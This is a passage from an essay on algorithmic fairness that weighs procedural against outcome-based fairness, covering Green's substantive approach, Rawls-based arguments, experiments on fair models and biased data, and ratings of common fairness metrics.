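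For example, suppose a college that follows one of these rules admits students with an average exam mark of 70, and 20% of them come from a disadvantaged group. Without the rule, it could have admitted students with an average mark of 72, with 25% from that group. Anyone who wants better-prepared students or a more diverse class, and doesn't object to the other, will prefer to drop the rule. "Almost always" means that exceptions are vanishingly rare among the possible populations of applicants.

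This is a serious problem for anyone who defends such a rule as a way to help disadvantaged applicants, but less of a problem for someone who thinks the college shouldn't consider race at all. The proof judges the rule by people's preferences about which students get in, so it can show that the rule makes admissions worse by that standard, but not that the grounds of a decision don't matter.

### Green's substantive algorithmic fairness

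Even a process that makes no mistakes can pass on an injustice. A tool that correctly predicted which of the Broward County defendants would reoffend would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because it would make no errors. But if judges jailed everyone it flagged, they would jail 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones, matching the recorded reoffending rates. Green argues that past and present discrimination has created the conditions behind such gaps, and that using a perfect tool would in effect punish Black communities for having lived in those conditions.

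Green uses the term "formal algorithmic fairness" for the usual practice of studying a decision in isolation from what comes before and after it. Researchers who work this way respond to the impossibility results in two main ways. Some hold that a court should judge defendants only on how likely they are to reoffend, and accept the unequal error rates that result. Others measure the conflict between the fairness metrics and look for a tolerable balance. Green rejects both responses because they take for granted the gap in reoffending and the practice of jailing people for being high-risk.

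Green argues that the impossibility results pose such a troubling dilemma only when an oppressed group is more likely to have a certain trait and the institution penalises people for having it. Green would try to change both conditions.

Green's "relational response" is to reduce the gap between the groups. In the earlier lending example, 50 of 100 people in one group would repay, but only 20 of 100 in the other. If better schools and jobs raised the lower figure to 50, the lender could approve 40 repayers and 10 defaulters in each group, and all the metrics would match. For bail, Green suggests extending access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which reduce crime, and decriminalising behaviour that governments had outlawed to subjugate minorities.

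The structural response is to make a bad score less harmful. If a court offered high-risk defendants support rather than jailing them, a false positive would waste some money, but no one would lose their freedom. Green reports that several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and that reoffending has not risen there.

In the approach Green calls "substantive algorithmic fairness", reformers first ask whether a social hierarchy lies behind an inequality or whether the decision makes such a hierarchy worse. They then look for reforms, and only after that consider whether an algorithm could help. Several American states, for example, use algorithms to clear old criminal records faster. Where no hierarchy is involved, Green accepts the ordinary metrics.

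Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem supports the relational response because it makes an exception for groups with equal base rates. The structural response leaves the metrics in conflict but makes the decisions less consequential. Both could take years, and Green admits that many worthwhile reforms won't be achievable soon. Until then, judges still have to decide whether a 40% risk is too high. Green's argument is more convincing about where reformers should put their effort than about which threshold courts should use in the meantime.

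Green also gives process more weight than a simple outcome view would. People disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in deciding which are. His approach therefore relies on participation to define what counts as a good outcome.

### Is a separate measure of process superfluous?

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp consider a different reason to measure only outcomes. They ask when someone assessing an AI system should split a concept such as justice into parts and measure each one. The split has to reflect a real difference. Having one kind of justice for procedures whose names begin with A to M and another for the rest would be pointless. Hearts and kidneys are worth distinguishing because they do different things, even though every animal with one has the other.

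Distributive justice concerns benefits and harms, while procedural justice concerns how people make decisions. The two seem distinct, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp read Rawls as linking them, so that we must consider a procedure's outcomes to judge whether it is just. If outcomes were all we needed to consider, a separate measure of process would be superfluous. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp keep both measures because Rawls's account is controversial and still debated.

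A better reason to keep both is that outcomes alone don't show whether a process was followed. In Rawls's gambling example, an assessor who looked only at the final distribution of money would miss what matters, whether the players actually placed the bets. The superfluity argument works better for choosing between institutions, because the difference principle compares them by their expected effects. A regulator could use those effects to help choose a lending rule, but would still have to look at the process to find out whether the lender had followed the rule.

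Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also give an example of a good distribution with a bad procedure. An employer that hires by lottery can satisfy demographic parity, but the lottery "feels far from fair" because it ignores applicants' merits. They suggest that procedural fairness might be measured here by whether the people selected do well in the job. But that is another outcome measure, and an employer could pass it by secretly buying applicants' medical records and hiring the healthiest.

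### What defenders of process reply

One reply is that outcomes are often hard to observe. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have. If it wrongly turned away many good borrowers from one group, its records might never show the mistake. The effects of a loan on someone's life may also take ten years to appear, while an auditor can inspect the lender's rules before it rejects anyone. Consequentialists can accept all this and still treat a fair process only as evidence that the outcomes will be good.

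A deeper reply is that people are owed respect as well as good results. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) discuss opaque AI tools that assist judges and connect the legal right to an explanation with the values served by being able to contest a decision. A defendant has reason to want an explanation and a chance to contest the judge's decision even if it is correct. Job seekers similarly valued an appeal about as much when the hiring system made few mistakes as when it made many.

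Consequentialists could count disrespect as a bad outcome. They would then have to decide how many extra loans make up for ignoring one person's appeal, and there is no obvious way to do that. They would also have to say whether it is bad for a bank to delete an appeal unread if the applicant never finds out and would have lost anyway. If they say it is bad in itself, they have accepted most of what defenders of process claim.

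Defenders also argue that a good result reached on bad grounds is fragile. Suppose applicants from group A score 10 marks higher than applicants from group B on a college's entrance exam because they went to better schools. The college adds 10 marks to every group B score, and the admission rates match. If group B's schools improve and the gap shrinks to 4 marks, the same rule puts group B 6 marks ahead. Without any adjustment, though, group B would have started 10 marks behind, and the college could keep the adjustment accurate by checking the gap every year. The danger is greater when a neural network has learned such an adjustment itself, because the college may not know there is anything to check.

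### Do fair processes lead to fair outcomes?

If fair processes reliably led to fair outcomes, it would matter less which came first. Some evidence is encouraging. For example, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that models using widely accepted features on the COMPAS data had small gaps in error rates. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* tests this link more directly by varying the fairness of the data and of the model separately.

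The researchers used six real data sets and one simulated one. They measured outcome fairness by the gap in demographic parity, and called a data set biased if the recorded outcomes already had such a gap. Three of the real data sets had gaps below 10 percentage points, so the researchers resampled those three to widen the gaps. In the simulated data, a person with a good outcome belonged to the advantaged group with probability *p*, and a person with a bad outcome belonged to it with probability 1 − *p*. Good and bad outcomes were about equally common, so the gap between the groups was about 2*p* − 1, which is zero when *p* is 0.5 and 30 points when *p* is 0.65.

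To measure process, they used Wang and colleagues' attribution test, on which a score near 1 is fair. They also found a way to build the comparison into training. Each person *i* is matched with the most similar person in the other group. If **e**<sub>*i*</sub> and **e**′<sub>*i*</sub> are the attributions for the two people, the program minimises

prediction loss + *α* × average of |**e**<sub>*i*</sub> − **e**′<sub>*i*</sub>|,

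where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across features. A positive *α* penalises the model for treating similar people differently. With a negative *α*, the program rewards it for doing so, which gave the researchers unfair models to study.

They also needed unbiased versions of the real data, so they used a program that rewrites the records to hide any information about group. A model trained on these records couldn't favour either group, even with a negative *α*. To make unfair models possible, the researchers put a group label back. In one version this was the person's real group and in another it was random. The table shows the gap in positive predictions, in percentage points, with the random label in the column for unbiased data and an unfair model. (The simulated data needed no rewriting or new label.)

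| Data set | Unbiased data, fair model | Biased data, fair model | Unbiased data, unfair model | Biased data, unfair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1.8 | 5.5 | 37.5 | 17.8 |
| Bank marketing | 0.3 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| COMPAS | 5.3 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 28.4 |
| Credit default | 0.7 | 5.8 | 46.6 | 14.6 |
| KDD census | 0.6 | 2.6 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| Law school | 0.2 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 25.5 |
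| Simulated | 1.2 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 34.2 |

Outcomes were nearly equal when both the data and the model were fair. Biased data or an unfair model alone widened the gap, although biased data barely widened it for the law school.

The researchers conclude that an unfair model usually matters more than biased data. The experiment can't really show this, because they chose how unfair to make the models. In the Adult data, the unfair model had a gap of 37.5 points with unbiased data and 17.8 with biased data. The gap was larger with unbiased data because the researchers had set *α* to −0.10 there and to −0.02 with biased data, which pushed the model towards unfairness five times as hard. On COMPAS, biased data raised the gap from 5.3 to 26.1 points even with a fair model, and making the model unfair as well added only 2.3.

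The tiny gap for the law school is also less impressive than it looks. About 89% of the students in these records passed the bar exam, according to Germino and colleagues' figures. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right about 89% of the time and have no gap, and the fair model may have come close to doing that.

### When the two kinds of fairness conflict

In a further experiment, the researchers used simple linear models and set the weight on group membership by hand. With a weight of zero, the process was fair, but bias in the data still produced a gap in outcomes. Favouring the advantaged group widened the gap. Favouring the disadvantaged group narrowed it until the bias in the model cancelled the bias in the data and outcomes were about equal. Beyond that point, a gap opened in the other direction. The researchers found the same pattern in the simulated data, where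 they tried 2,500 combinations of the two biases. Equal outcomes can therefore come from a fair model with fair data or from two biases that cancel out.

The researchers also compared training a model for a fair process with training it for fair outcomes. Training for a fair process raised the average procedural score from 0.16 to 0.92. It also cut the average gap in outcomes from 19.1 points to 12.2, but added about 9 mistakes per 1,000 predictions. The gap rose only on COMPAS, from 23.9 points to 26.1.

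The researchers tried three standard methods of training for equal outcomes, and all of them greatly reduced the gap. But the procedural score stayed close to zero on most data sets, and it fell on COMPAS and the law school data, where the ordinary models had been reasonably fair by this measure. The attributions showed that the models had started to use sex, race or marital status in favour of the disadvantaged group.

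Procedural fairness and fair outcomes sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. If a model favours the advantaged group, removing that preference improves both. Once the model treats similar people alike, any remaining gap in outcomes between groups comes from differences in the data, and the model can close it only by treating similar people differently.

The researchers prefer to correct the data and then train a fair model on them. That makes sense if the records are wrong, for example because biased managers gave women low ratings. But if the records correctly show that one group has lower incomes, rewriting them hides the difference without changing the incomes. Fahimi and colleagues point out that the right response depends on whether the system introduced the bias or reflects inequality in society.

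Germino and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers have to aim for both fair outcomes and a fair process to get both. Two methods designed to equalise outcomes did worse on EDiff, their measure of process fairness, than a network trained with no fairness goal. Networks trained only for EDiff had the worst predictive performance. They also compared their combined method with five others under every possible weighting of predictive performance, equal approval rates and EDiff. Their method came first for 59% of the weightings, while the runner-up came first for 17%. The comparison favours their method, since none of the other five was designed to lower EDiff, but it shows that a model can do reasonably well on all three.

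### Five metrics by procedural standards

Developers who choose a metric for its effect on outcomes may also want to know how fair the choice will seem as a procedure. In *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) rated five common approaches by Leventhal's six rules. The simplest, "fairness through unawareness", leaves protected attributes out of the model. The other four are demographic parity; equalized odds; accuracy parity, which requires predictions to be right equally often in each group; and equality of opportunity, which requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection whatever their group.

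| Rule | Unawareness | Demographic parity, accuracy parity | Equality of opportunity, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | High | High | High |
| Accuracy | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ethicality | Low | High | High |
| Representativeness | Low | High | Moderate |
| Bias suppression | Low | Moderate | High |
| Correctability | Low | Low | Low |

Unawareness works poorly because a model can find substitutes for the information its designers remove. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Morse and colleagues recommend the two parity metrics when an organisation is worried about under-representation, as in hiring, and equality of opportunity when it wants to remove barriers to entry. They compare equality of opportunity to American football's Rooney Rule, introduced in 2002, which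 requires teams to interview minority candidates for head-coaching jobs. Three years later, the share of Black coaches had risen from 6% to 22%.

Morse and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement of what each metric can signal to people, and ran no experiments to test them. Some of the ratings are doubtful. Demographic parity is rated high for consistency, but the split model in the earlier lending example satisfied it while applying a different rule to each group. The low scores for correctability are the most convincing, since no statistic gives a rejected applicant a way to challenge a mistake. Morse and colleagues conclude that organisations need people to monitor the decisions and step in when something goes wrong.

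### What remains when the facts are agreed

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a firm. Its model scores applicants using only a skills test and relevant experience, which everyone accepts, and weighs them the same way for both groups. It selects 200 people from group A and 50 from group B. Both sides agree that the scores predict performance equally well in each group, and that the gap exists because group B had worse schools and fewer internships. They also agree that the firm could select 125 from each group with a small loss in performance.

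Someone who judges the process by its features and weights will call it fair and say that the injustice lies in the schools, while someone who puts outcomes first will say the firm should change its rule if the benefit to group B outweighs the costs. More data wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whether the 75 people in group A who would lose their places could complain of anything beyond the loss itself. On the procedural view, each could complain that the firm passed her over for someone with a lower score because of her group. Someone who puts outcomes first would count her loss exactly as much as an equal gain to someone else and say she has no further complaint.

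They may also disagree about who is responsible. The employer has done its job if it owes applicants only an even-handed assessment, but not if it must help repair injustices it didn't cause. Some defenders of process would side with the critics. Under the Like Cases Maxim, two applicants with the same score may not count as alike if one had far worse schooling, and Rawls would deny that the employer's procedure could make its results just in a society with such unequal schooling.

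The opposite case is harder for the outcome view. Another firm selects 125 people from each group, and they perform just as well. But its model marks down group B's accent and offsets this with a bonus for group B's postcodes. A consequentialist could object that the balance might fail later, or that people might find out and feel insulted. If neither will ever happen, the objection disappears, but marking someone down for an accent still seems wrong. This is a good reason to think that outcomes aren't all that matters, just as the first firm is a good reason to doubt that acceptable features and equal weights are enough.

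*Designing Equitable Algorithms* accepts that people can defend fairness rules either as principles or as rough guides to good results. It gives two reasons someone might want a race-blind diabetes tool. The first is that deciding by group membership is inherently wrong, and the second is that it reinforces damaging beliefs about racial differences. The second reason is a prediction about consequences, so evidence could show it is wrong. Evidence about patients' health can't refute the first, although it can show how many more cases of diabetes a race-blind tool would miss.
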